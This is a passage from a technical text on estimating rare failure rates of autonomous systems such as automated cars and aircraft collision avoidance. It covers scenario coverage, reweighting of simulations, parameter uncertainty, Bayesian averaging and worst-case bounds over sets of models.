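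Engineers can look for missing categories by checking how much of a recording the existing ones cover. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) found that ten categories covered about 75 percent of the time in the highD data. In the rest, either no other vehicle was nearby or none matched a category description. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" raised coverage to 100 percent.

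A set of scenarios can cover everything in a recording and still miss events that happen on the road. The highD data contain a little over 40,000 km of driving. If there were one wrong-way driver per million km, a recording of that length would have a 96 percent chance of containing none, and the coverage score would still be 100 percent. The 2021 study leaves open how many categories a full assessment needs, and suggests starting from an existing list of 67.

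### Estimating the share of unseen scenarios

The number of rare types in a sample provides information about types that are not in it. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) states for streams of data, is

probability that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of events

Suppose engineers sort 100,000 traffic events into types and find 12 types with a single event each. They would then estimate that 12 in 100,000 future events will belong to types they haven't seen. If the agent crashes in 1 of 100 such events, the unseen types add 1.2 crashes per million traffic events. The engineers have to assume that crash probability, because the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen types are.

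The estimated unseen share also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. It is 100 percent if every event counts as its own type, and probably zero if there are only ten broad types. A sensible rule is to separate events when the agent's chance of failing is likely to differ between them. Even a type that engineers have seen may have too few examples for testing, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with less than a chosen amount of data.

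Engineers often check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it looks low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a limit on the probability that the next test reveals a new type of failure, and this limit stays valid however often engineers check it. The method works like a bet against the claim that this probability is at least u. Each test that reveals no new type multiplies the stake by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and each test that reveals one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, so a 20-fold increase is evidence against the claim at 95 percent confidence.

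For u = 0.001 and the largest bet, that takes about 3,000 consecutive tests without a new type of failure, the same as the 3/n limit. The actual method needs more tests because it divides the stake among many bet sizes and starting times. It also assumes that tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution of real use. The tests can come from a different distribution if developers know how it differs from real use, but no calculation of this kind can account for an unknown change.

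### When exposure changes

If encounters happened independently at a constant rate, the number per hour would follow a Poisson distribution. The hourly counts in the 2021 study, which covered 63 hours, did not follow one for any of the three categories. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that the rate depends on the road, the driver and the time of day. An average rate from one mixture of roads therefore does not apply to another.

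Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) note in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that scenario databases usually cover one region or country, and they describe European projects that let users search several databases at once. Searching several databases helps engineers find missing categories, but databases of crashes can't show how often a scenario occurs in ordinary driving. Engineers need continuous recordings to measure that frequency, including the hours in which nothing happens.

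Seasons can change the failure probability as well as the exposure. In the 2021 study, limiting the car's braking to 3 m/s², as on a slippery road, made injuries about 50 times as likely when the car ahead braked. The average risk in this category is therefore about 1.5 times the dry-road risk if 1 percent of driving is on slippery roads, and about 5.9 times if the share rises to 10 percent in winter. Both figures assume that the car ahead brakes as often and as hard on slippery roads as on dry ones, which may not be true.

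The agent's own driving also affects the situations it faces. An agent that leaves large gaps may have fewer close encounters with the car ahead but more cars cutting in. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the 2021 method for taking its exposures from human drivers. In one of that method's categories, a car ahead counts as slower if it travels at no more than 90 percent of the following car's speed. A car ahead at 90 km/h therefore counts as slower for a human driving at 100 km/h, but not for an agent driving at 95 km/h.

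Engineers can partly correct for this with de Gelder, Cator and colleagues' sampling method, which lets them fix the agent's speed and sample the other parameters from recorded events with similar speeds. This doesn't correct the number of encounters. For common scenarios, engineers can count encounters during supervised drives with the agent itself, and 1,000 km would be enough for the cut-ins in the first example. For wrong-way drivers, they would have to use other records, such as police reports, and estimate how many cases go unreported.

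## Testing how the estimate changes with the model

A failure-rate estimate for a complete system depends on dozens of assumptions, from the shape of a braking distribution to the number of cut-ins per hour. In a sensitivity analysis, engineers change these assumptions and see how much the estimate changes. The analysis shows where better data would help most, but not which version of an assumption is right.

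1. **List the assumptions**, including those that look like technical details, such as independence between time steps or a limit on braking.
2. **Choose a defensible range for each.** For a fitted parameter, the standard error is a starting point. For a distribution's shape, try the other shapes that fit the data about as well.
3. **Recalculate the failure rate** at both ends of each range and at some points in between.
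4. **Rank the assumptions** by how far they move the estimate.
5. **Report the range with the estimate**, and name the assumption that causes most of it.

For the agent that fails when one sensor error exceeds 4.5 nominal standard deviations, the results might look like this:

| Assumption | Range | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | – | 3.4 |
| Mean error | −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations | 2.7 to 4.3 |
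| Standard deviation | 10% smaller to 10% larger | 0.3 to 21 |
| Shape | Gaussian, or Student t with 5 degrees of freedom | 3.4 to 1,070 |

The shape of the tail matters most, so the next measurements should be of the tail. The range of estimates from different models has no probability attached, unlike a bootstrap interval, and trying a few alternatives doesn't find the worst case among all plausible models. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss the effect of changing several together. If the standard deviation is 10 percent larger and the mean error is 0.05 standard deviations higher than assumed, the agent fails 26 times per million. Adding the two separate increases to the original estimate gives only 22.

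### Reweighting old simulations

Engineers often don't need new simulations to test a new disturbance model. They can multiply each simulated failure by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

μ(new) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p_new(τ)/p_old(τ) over the simulated failures

This is importance sampling with the old model as the proposal. If the original runs were sampled from a different proposal q, the weight is p_new(τ)/q(τ). In the example, increasing the standard deviation by 10 percent gives an error of 4.5 nominal standard deviations a weight of 5.3 and an error of 5 a weight of 8.0. The weights average 6.3 over all failures, which raises the estimate from 3.4 to 21 per million.

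Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few failures carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n if all n failures have the same weight and approaches 1 if one failure has nearly all the weight. The relative standard error of the new estimate is about 1/√n_eff. With 100 failures in the example, n_eff is about 96, so reweighting loses almost no precision.

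For the agent that fails when the sum of 200 errors is too large, the same 10 percent change reduces n_eff from 100 to about 1. The weight is a product of 200 ratios, and most of its variation comes from differences between individual errors that don't affect the sum. Engineers who know that only the sum matters can instead use the ratio of the sum's densities under the two models as the weight, which raises n_eff to 96.

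A high n_eff can still be misleading. Under the t distribution in the table, 44 percent of failures have errors above 5.4 standard deviations, but only about 1 in 100 failures simulated under the Gaussian does. Reweighting 100 Gaussian failures would typically give roughly 700 failures per million instead of 1,070, with an n_eff of roughly 25. This n_eff looks usable only because the formula leaves out the very large weights of failures that did not occur in the simulation. The true variance of the weights is infinite, as it also is when reweighting to a Gaussian whose standard deviation is more than 41 percent larger.

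A proposal designed for one nominal model can have the same limit. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) draw disturbances from Gaussians centred on the most probable failures, each with the same covariance as the nominal model. This saves many simulations under the nominal model but draws few samples from the far tail, which matters more under a wider model. Engineers who plan a sensitivity analysis can instead use a mixture of K proposals, one suited to each model they want to test. The weights for each of these models are then at most K times as large as with its own proposal.

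When there are only a few disturbances, engineers can avoid using weights. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018) divides the space of disturbances into boxes, finds the boxes that lead to an accident, and adds up their probabilities. In the paper's example, an aircraft with a faulty altimeter flies between two mountain peaks, and the pilot's reaction time follows an exponential distribution with an assumed mean of 30 seconds. To test a mean of 40 seconds, engineers would mainly have to recalculate the probability of each box.

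### The slope of the failure probability

For small changes, a single number per parameter is enough. Let θ be a parameter of the disturbance model. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(τ) over failing trajectories, so the derivative of its logarithm is

d ln μ/dθ = (1/μ) × sum of dp(τ)/dθ = (1/μ) × sum of p(τ) · d ln p(τ)/dθ

Since p(τ)/μ is the probability of a trajectory given that it fails, the right-hand side is the average over failures of d ln p(τ)/dθ, which statisticians call the score. Engineers can calculate this average from the failures they already have.

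For a Gaussian error x with standard deviation σ, the score with respect to ln σ is x²/σ² − 1. It averages zero over all errors. Over errors beyond 4.5 standard deviations, x²/σ² averages 22.2, so the slope is about 21. A 1 percent increase in σ should therefore raise the failure probability by about 21 percent, which is close to the exact increase of 23 percent. For a 10 percent increase, linear extrapolation gives a failure probability about three times as high, but the true factor is six. Changes this large therefore need reweighting or new runs.

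A hundred failures are enough to estimate this slope to within about 0.2. If engineers instead ran two independent sets of simulations, one with σ and one with 1.01σ, and got about 100 failures in each, they would measure a 23 percent change with a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The score is a sum over time steps, so it becomes noisier over long trajectories. For the 200 errors, the standard error of the slope is about 2.

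Engineers rank parameters by multiplying each slope by the parameter's uncertainty. In the example, this gives 21 × 0.1 = 2.1 for the standard deviation and 4.7 × 0.05 = 0.24 for the mean.

An analyst can also start from the target failure rate and calculate how wrong the model could be before the agent misses it. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for every shift in a system's inputs that keeps its average loss below a limit, and measures robustness by the size of the set of these shifts. The paper applies the method to driving software and to a system that detects runway incursions. If the example agent may fail at most 10 times per million encounters, the real standard deviation can be up to 5.5 percent larger than the nominal one. An estimate from 50 observations can't rule out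 a larger error. With about 660 observations, 5.5 percent would equal two standard errors of the estimate.

### Changes that need new simulations

Reweighting and slopes use only the failures that occurred under the old model. Suppose the example agent also fails when the error is below −6 standard deviations. Under the Gaussian, such errors occur about once in a billion encounters, so 100 simulated failures will almost certainly include none. Under the t distribution, they occur 287 times per million encounters, and the reweighted estimate misses all of them. If a disturbance has zero probability under the old model, as braking harder than 4 m/s² does in the table-based highway traffic, no number of simulations under that model will include it.

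Changing the model's structure causes similar problems. An independent-error model has no correlation parameter, so its slopes don't show how the estimate changes with correlation. Engineers can add this parameter and reweight the trajectories, but the weights soon become useless as the correlation increases. Over 200 Gaussian errors, a correlation of 0.1 between successive errors reduces the effective number of trajectories to about an eighth of the actual number, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to less than a billionth.

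A new driver model usually requires new simulations because its cars respond differently to the same situation, and the old trajectories may be impossible under the new model. Changing the model can greatly change the number of crashes. The highway agent tested earlier had no crashes in SUMO traffic but 276 in table-based traffic.

Even a change that looks like simple added noise can require new simulation runs. Safety studies of aircraft collision avoidance often simulate each encounter without altimeter errors, then add a random error to the final vertical separation. Stroeve (2025), in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, included the errors in the simulation itself, where they can change the advice pilots receive. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically without errors. With errors, the system told a descending pilot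 to descend faster rather than climb, and the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other. The usual calculation assumes a combined altimeter error with a standard deviation of 76 feet, so it would treat this outcome as a 17-standard-deviation event.

Stroeve compared the two methods for both TCAS II, the system in current airliners, and its successor, ACAS Xa. The table shows how much higher the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was when the simulation included the errors.

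| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Each set contains 50,000 generated encounters that are not weighted by how often such encounters occur, so the percentages don't apply directly to real airspace. Stroeve suggests that developers may have tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that added altimeter errors afterwards, which would make it less robust to errors that affect its advice.

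### Swapping encounter and pilot models

The clearest experiments that change the whole model come from the work that led to ACAS Xa. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) compares TCAS with a new logic that a computer had optimised for a simple model of aircraft motion. The comparison used a million encounters from each of two encounter models, with and without sensor errors. In the white-noise model, two aircraft approach almost head-on and accelerate at random. The radar-based model is a network of probabilities fitted to nine months of radar recordings.

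| Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | TCAS | New logic |
|---|---|---|
| White-noise model, perfect sensors | 61 | 1 |
| White-noise model, sensor errors | 75 | 29 |
| Radar-based model, perfect sensors | 154 | 61 |
| Radar-based model, sensor errors | 143 | 70 |

The importance of one assumption can depend on another. With perfect sensors, changing the encounter model multiplied the TCAS rate by 2.5, while sensor errors changed it by less than a quarter under either model. For the new logic, sensor errors raised the rate from 1 to 29 in white-noise encounters but only by 15 percent in radar-based ones. The 29-fold increase is very imprecise because the lower rate is based on a single collision, but the contrast is clear. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos explain that in head-on encounters, sensor errors can make the logic misjudge the other aircraft's heading and give no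 alert.

The new logic did better than TCAS in all four tests, but its advantage fell from a factor of 61 to about 2. The new logic also had a higher penalty for alerts in the radar-based tests, so only the TCAS column compares exactly the same system under both encounter models.

In an earlier test in Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's report, also with radar-based encounters and no sensor errors, the TCAS rate was 11,300 per million, 73 times the figure in the table. TCAS gave an alert in 93 percent of those encounters, compared with 47 percent in the later test, so more of the aircraft probably started on a collision course. Interpreting a rate per encounter therefore requires knowing how the test defined an encounter.

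The pilot model also matters. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer started with a pilot who always responds after 5 seconds to a first instruction and 3 seconds to later ones. They then gave the pilot a fixed chance of responding each second, with the same average delays. In one version of this model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a changed instruction follows no instruction, while in the other the pilot may keep following the old one. They tested TCAS and logics optimised for different pilot models in 500,000 radar-based encounters.

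| Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | TCAS | Logic built for fixed delays | Logic built for random delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delays | 113 | 58 | 59 |
| Random delays, follows no instruction meanwhile | 269 | 140 | 72 |
| Random delays, may follow the old instruction | 206 | 93 | 65 |

Although the average delays were the same, the TCAS rate more than doubled in one case and nearly doubled in the other. The two new logics performed equally well with fixed delays, but one had about twice as many near collisions as the other when pilots followed no instruction during the delay.

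Stroeve also found that pilot behaviour usually contributed more to the collision probability than sensor errors or the difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored the instructions. When that pilot responded slowly, they had a near mid-air collision, because the late manoeuvre conflicted with the other aircraft's. Testing only a normal response and no response would have missed this.

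### Errors in the operational profile

Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the assumed distribution of a program's use, such as how often users call each function. It plays the same role as exposure does for driving scenarios. Engineers who have recorded the failures of each function can therefore recalculate the failure rate for a new profile without more testing. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* proposes a method for updating a reliability estimate in this way when usage changes. As with reweighting, the failure rate of an untested function remains unknown.

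In this calculation, the failure rate changes linearly with each function's share of use. By contrast, *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* found that errors in the estimates from four reliability models grew nonlinearly with errors in the operational profile. These models predict future failures from those found in testing. The study represented programs as random flow graphs and introduced errors into their profiles. One possible reason for the nonlinear growth is that a wrong profile changes which faults testers find and remove, as well as how much each remaining fault counts.

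Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a program whose faults they knew in advance, so they could compare the predictions of reliability-growth models with the program's actual reliability. Developers of autonomous agents can set up a similar test by treating a detailed simulator as the real world. They fit a simpler disturbance model to a limited sample of the simulator's traffic, use it to estimate the agent's failure rate, and compare that estimate with the agent's failure rate in the simulator. Repeating this with different samples and simple models shows which modelling choices cause the largest errors.

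## Adding parameter uncertainty to the confidence interval

A sensitivity analysis shows how much an error in a parameter would change the estimated failure rate, but not how large that error is likely to be. When engineers have fitted the parameter to recorded data, they can estimate its likely error and include it in the confidence interval.

To add parameter uncertainty to the confidence interval, engineers need to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The gap that the next driver leaves when cutting in varies by chance, and more data won't make it predictable. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. The average gap over all such drivers is a fixed number that engineers know only approximately. More recordings reduce this epistemic uncertainty. A simulation reproduces the chance variation by drawing random gaps, but it leaves out the epistemic uncertainty if engineers treat the fitted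 average as the true one.

Let θ̂ be the fitted parameters, μ(θ̂) the failure probability under the model with those parameters, and μ̂ the estimate from a finite number of simulations. The variance of the estimate then has two parts:

Var(μ̂) = Var[μ(θ̂)] + E[Var(μ̂ | θ̂)]

The first term is the input uncertainty, which arises because a different set of recordings would have given different parameters. The second is the sampling error, the only part an ordinary confidence interval for a simulated failure rate includes.

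### Refitting the model to resampled data

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, estimate the input uncertainty without running any new simulations:

1. Fit the disturbance model to the recorded events and run the simulations once.
2. Resample the recorded events with replacement, as in the bootstrap described earlier, and refit the model.
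3. Reweight the original simulations to get the failure probability under the refitted model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95 percent confidence interval.

They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5, which is 2.9 in 10 million. They generated observations, estimated the mean and standard deviation from them, and calculated confidence intervals with and without input uncertainty. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size.

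| Observations | Intervals containing the true value, sampling error only | Intervals containing the true value, with input uncertainty | Average width with input uncertainty, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 0.22 |

All the intervals were supposed to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. With 100 observations, the correct interval is on average 46 times as wide as the probability itself, so 100 observations provide very little information about an event this rare.

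Huang and colleagues then estimated the crash probability for an automated car when another car cuts in at about 30 m/s. They fitted exponential distributions to 1/R and 1/TTC from 12,304 recorded lane changes and ran 100,000 simulations. Including input uncertainty raised the upper confidence limit to about 1.5 times its previous value. As they added simulations, the ordinary interval kept shrinking, while the interval that included input uncertainty settled at a constant width.

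Reusing the simulations avoids rerunning all 100,000 for each of 1,000 refits, which would take 100 million runs. Engineers should still check the effective sample size for each refit. If they have to rerun the simulations, they can use far fewer refits. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) obtained reasonable intervals for a simulated queue from three or four refits with 50 runs each. With so few refits, the method needs a larger multiplier for the standard error, which widens the interval.

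### What 1,000 observations can support

Suppose engineers fit a Gaussian to 1,000 recorded sensor errors, and the agent's failure threshold is 4.5 fitted standard deviations from the mean. Call this distance z. Errors in the fitted mean and standard deviation both affect it, and for n independent observations its standard error is

√((1 + z²/2)/n) = √(11.1/1,000) ≈ 0.105

The 95 percent interval for z therefore runs from about 4.29 to 4.71, and the failure probability from about 8.8 down to 1.3 in a million. The estimate of 3.4 in a million is uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 in each direction, and running more simulations would not reduce this uncertainty.

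The input uncertainty gives a relative standard error of about 50 percent. Plain Monte Carlo with 29 million runs adds a sampling error of 10 percent, which raises the total only to 51 percent because the variances add. To reduce the input uncertainty to 10 percent, the engineers would need about 25,000 recorded errors. Counting failures directly in recorded data would take about 29 million recorded errors for the same precision. The Gaussian assumption accounts for the difference because it lets the engineers estimate the frequency of extreme errors from ordinary ones.

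### A risk estimate from 63 hours of driving

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, calculated the uncertainty of a complete risk estimate, including exposure. They used the 63 hours of recordings described earlier and a simple cruise control that could brake at up to 6 m/s², without a human driver to intervene. They estimated three standard errors:

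- for the exposure, from how much the number of encounters varied between hours
- for the effect of limited data on the crash probability, from 1,000 resampled datasets, with a new kernel density estimate for each and the original simulations reweighted
- for the effect of limited simulation, from the spread of the 10,000 weighted runs

| Category | Crashes per 1,000 encounters | Standard error from limited data | Standard error from limited simulation | Crashes per hour, with total standard error |
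|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Cut-in | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.09 | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| Approaching a slower car | 9.2 | 5.1 | 0.13 | 0.043 ± 0.024 |

Limited data caused at least ten times as much error as limited simulation in every category. Uncertainty in exposure also contributed little, at most about 7 percent of the variance of the crash rate. Better estimates would therefore need more driving data. If the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, reducing the standard error for cut-ins from 75 percent of the estimate to 10 percent would take about 3,500 hours of recorded driving. A system good enough to sell would crash much less often, and de Gelder and Op den Camp expect that estimating its crash rate would take far more data.

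A single event can noticeably change such an estimate. About 37 hours into the recordings, a car travelling at 27.9 m/s approaches another travelling at 11.5 m/s. Adding this event produced a visible peak in the estimated crash rate for its category.

Subtracting two standard errors from the cut-in estimate gives a negative crash rate, which is impossible. Percentiles of the resampled estimates, or an interval for the logarithm of the rate, would avoid this. Kernel estimates also tend to give higher crash probabilities when data are scarce, and resampling doesn't correct this because the resampled datasets are no larger than the original.

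### Events from the same driver or trip

Resampling single events treats them as independent, but events from the same trip share a driver, a road and the weather. If each trip contains m events, and two events from the same trip have a correlation of ρ, then n events provide about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 63 hours contain 1,300 cases of the car ahead braking, or about 65 for each of the 20 drivers. With a correlation of only 0.05 between events from the same driver, they would be worth about 310 independent events, and the standard error would roughly double.

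De Gelder and Op den Camp tested whether the number of encounters in one hour was related to the numbers in the hours before. They found signs of a relationship only for approaching a slower car (p = 0.023). This test can detect busy periods, but it can't show whether one driver consistently follows more closely than another.

In the sensor example, the standard deviation matters most, so engineers should check whether errors from the same trip tend to be similar in size. Suppose the 1,000 errors come from 20 trips of 50 each, and rain makes all the errors larger on some trips. If the squared errors within a trip have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 errors estimate the standard deviation about as precisely as 170 independent errors would. The failure probability is then uncertain by a factor of roughly 10 in either direction, instead of 2.6.

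Engineers can account for this by resampling whole trips or drivers. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the same idea to scenes, since its 6,019 video frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Each resample draws 150 scenes with replacement and keeps every evaluated frame from them. The method works poorly with few groups, and 20 drivers is a small number. It also can't measure variation that isn't in the data. All 20 drivers followed the same 50 km route, so resampling their data can't show how much the crash rate varies between routes.

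### Averaging over the parameters

In the Bayesian approach, engineers express their uncertainty about the parameters as a prior distribution, update it with the data to get a posterior, and average the failure probability over the posterior. The formula that Werling and colleagues used to avoid a failure probability of zero gives such an average.

Averaging usually raises the estimate for a rare failure, because larger-than-expected disturbances raise the failure probability more than smaller ones lower it. In the sensor example, the failure rate is 0.3 per million if the standard deviation is 10 percent smaller than the fitted value and 21 per million if it is 10 percent larger. If the two are equally likely, the average is about 11 per million, three times the fitted estimate.

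For Gaussian errors and a standard prior that favours no particular values, the average has an exact formula, which replaces the Gaussian with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows the results for the sensor example, with approximate confidence intervals for comparison. The fitted estimate is 3.4 in every row.

| Independent observations | 95% interval, failures per million | Average over parameters, failures per million |
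|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 to 175 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.13 to 60 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 to 8.8 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 to 4.6 | 3.4 |

Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that this average can also be interpreted without a prior. They consider decision-makers who use limited data to set a safety threshold, such as the height of a flood barrier or an insurer's capital. Developers of automated vehicles do something similar when they increase the following distance until the simulated failure rate meets a target. If many developers each used 100 observations and aimed for 3.4 failures per million, their agents would fail 11 times per million on average. The developers who happened to underestimate the spread of the errors would cause most of the excess.

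With only 10 Gaussian observations and a target of 1 failure in 1,000, the average failure rate is about 10 in 1,000. Heavy tails do not necessarily raise this rate. It is 5.2 in 1,000 for both an exponential distribution and a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with one unknown parameter each, because taking logarithms turns the Pareto problem into the exponential one. The fitting method can matter more. For a Weibull distribution, maximum likelihood gave 32 failures in 1,000, compared with 13 for a method better suited to small samples. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that, for the families they study, setting the threshold from the Bayesian average brings the failure rate back to the target.

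The choice of prior matters most when failures are few. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many miles an automated fleet must drive to support a claim about its fatality rate. With one fatality, the required distance is 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior and 0.95 billion under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. With 43 fatalities, the distances are 6.40 and 6.33 billion miles. The paper recommends conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and use the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

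### Keeping an interval instead of an average

Some researchers object to any averaging over parameters. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) consider a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can provide probabilities for the wind, but nothing indicates how likely each mass is. They therefore keep the mass as an interval and look for a controller that works for every value in it.

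In their test, the drone had to reach a target position within 12 time steps without exceeding a speed limit. They designed one controller for a mass of exactly 1 kg and another for the whole interval of masses, and calculated the success probability that each should achieve from every starting state. When the real mass was at the edge of the interval, the first controller fell short of its calculated probability from 6 percent of starting states. In one set of simulations with a mass of 0.75 kg, it let the drone exceed the speed limit. The second controller achieved at least its calculated probability from every starting state, even for masses somewhat outside the interval.

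Replacing an interval with a uniform distribution can hide how little the engineers know. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies a number known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 by a random quantity with a median of 5. Assuming a uniform distribution for the first number, the product is below 1 about 15 percent of the time, but if the number is really 0.2, this happens half the time.

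Averaging over an uncertain parameter can even make the estimated risk fall as the data get worse. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) considers two satellites that are about to pass close to each other. If the best estimate puts them five times their combined radius apart, the collision probability given by the standard formula peaks at about 1.5 percent, when the standard deviation of the position error is 3.5 combined radii. If the tracking data are so poor that the standard deviation is 50 combined radii, the probability falls to 0.02 percent. The satellites are no safer, but the calculation spreads the probability over so many possible positions that little of it remains on a collision. The paper proves that for every method that expresses ignorance as an ordinary probability distribution, there are false statements to which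 the method is likely to assign high probability.

This reversal can occur when a failure requires a parameter to fall in a narrow range, such as the range of delays over which two control systems work against each other. It doesn't occur in the sensor example, where more uncertainty about the standard deviation puts more probability beyond the threshold.

Someone has to choose an interval's limits, and the interval may be too wide to support a decision. Whether an average or an interval is more useful depends on the decision. A regulator who approves many unrelated systems can use averages to predict the total number of failures. A company with one fleet has the same unknown error in every car, so adding more cars would not average it out. In the example with 100 observations, the fleet's failure rate could be 0.13 or 60 per million.

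### When the model family is wrong

All the intervals for the sensor example assume Gaussian errors. If the errors instead follow the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the agent fails about 1,070 times per million, far above the upper limit of 8.8 per million calculated from 1,000 observations. Resampling the recorded errors would show that the standard deviation is less certain than a Gaussian model implies, but would raise the upper limit only to roughly 20. With more data, the interval would narrow around the wrong value, 3.4.

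Huang and colleagues state that their method requires the true distribution to belong to the chosen family. In their lane-change test, input uncertainty raised the upper confidence limit by half, but the choice of family may explain much of the ninefold difference between the two earlier crash estimates from the Ann Arbor recordings. Estimates from flexible methods also depend on the choice of model. De Gelder and colleagues' kernel and normalizing-flow estimates differ by a factor of 40, far more than repeated fits of either method vary.

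A Bayesian can average over distribution families as well as parameters. If the Gaussian has a probability of 99 percent and the t distribution 1 percent, the average failure rate is about 14 per million, and the t distribution contributes more than three quarters of it. The result depends mainly on that 1 percent probability, which is hard to justify from data when the two families differ mostly beyond the largest recorded error.

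## Bounding the failure rate over a set of models

Engineers who can't justify a probability for each distribution family can instead calculate the highest failure probability over a set of disturbance models, called an ambiguity set. The set usually contains every model within a chosen distance, or radius, of the nominal one. If it includes the real distribution of disturbances, this highest value is an upper bound on the real failure probability. Engineers still have to choose the radius and the way of measuring distance, and changing the distance measure alone can change the bound by a factor of several hundred.

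### The worst model at a given Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model Q from the nominal model P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q/P)]

It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise. Let p be the failure probability under P and q the failure probability under Q. Separating the failures from the safe runs gives an exact formula:

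D(Q‖P) = d(q, p) + q · D(among failures) + (1 − q) · D(among safe runs)

d(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here d(q, p) is the divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities q and p. The other two terms compare the models within each group of runs and can't be negative, so d(q, p) is never larger than D(Q‖P). For a set of radius η, the bound is therefore the largest q for which d(q, p) ≤ η. The model that multiplies the probability of every failure by q/p and the probability of every safe run by (1 − q)/(1 − p) reaches this bound exactly, because it makes the other two terms zero. Engineers can calculate the bound from p and η alone, without running new simulations.

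The agent in the earlier example fails when one sensor error exceeds 4.5 nominal standard deviations, which happens 3.4 times per million encounters under the nominal model. A Gaussian with a 10 percent larger standard deviation has a divergence of ln(1/1.1) + (1.1² − 1)/2 ≈ 0.0097 from the nominal model and raises the failure probability about sixfold. The worst model with the same divergence raises it about 540-fold, to 1.8 in 1,000.

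The wider Gaussian changes the probability of every error, and nearly all errors are small. Only 0.2 percent of its divergence comes from d(q, p). The rest comes from changes within the two groups, which don't affect the failure probability. The worst model makes no such changes. It can also raise the failure probability with little divergence, because the divergence is an average over encounters and failures are rare. Each failure contributes ln(540) ≈ 6.3 to that average, but even under the worst model only 0.18 percent of encounters are failures.

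When the bound q is small but much larger than p, it approximately satisfies q · [ln(q/p) − 1] = η, so it depends on p only through a logarithm. If the agent failed a thousand times less often under the nominal model, the bound would fall only from 1.8 in 1,000 to about 0.85 in 1,000.

### Moving probability towards failure

A KL set can't contain a model that allows something the nominal model rules out, such as braking harder than 4 m/s² in the table-based highway traffic. The same problem arises when engineers use the recorded values themselves as the nominal model. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a KL set around such data can't contain the real distribution if it is continuous.

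The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every sensor error grows by 10 centimetres, for example, the distance between the old and new distributions is 10 centimetres.

The worst model in a Wasserstein set takes the safe outcomes that are closest to failure and moves them just across the threshold, until the average movement reaches the radius θ. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) derives this result and applies it to the probability that an insurer is ruined. The bound is the nominal probability of a larger failure set:

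bound = P(distance to failure ≤ c)

where c is the value at which the average distance moved equals θ.

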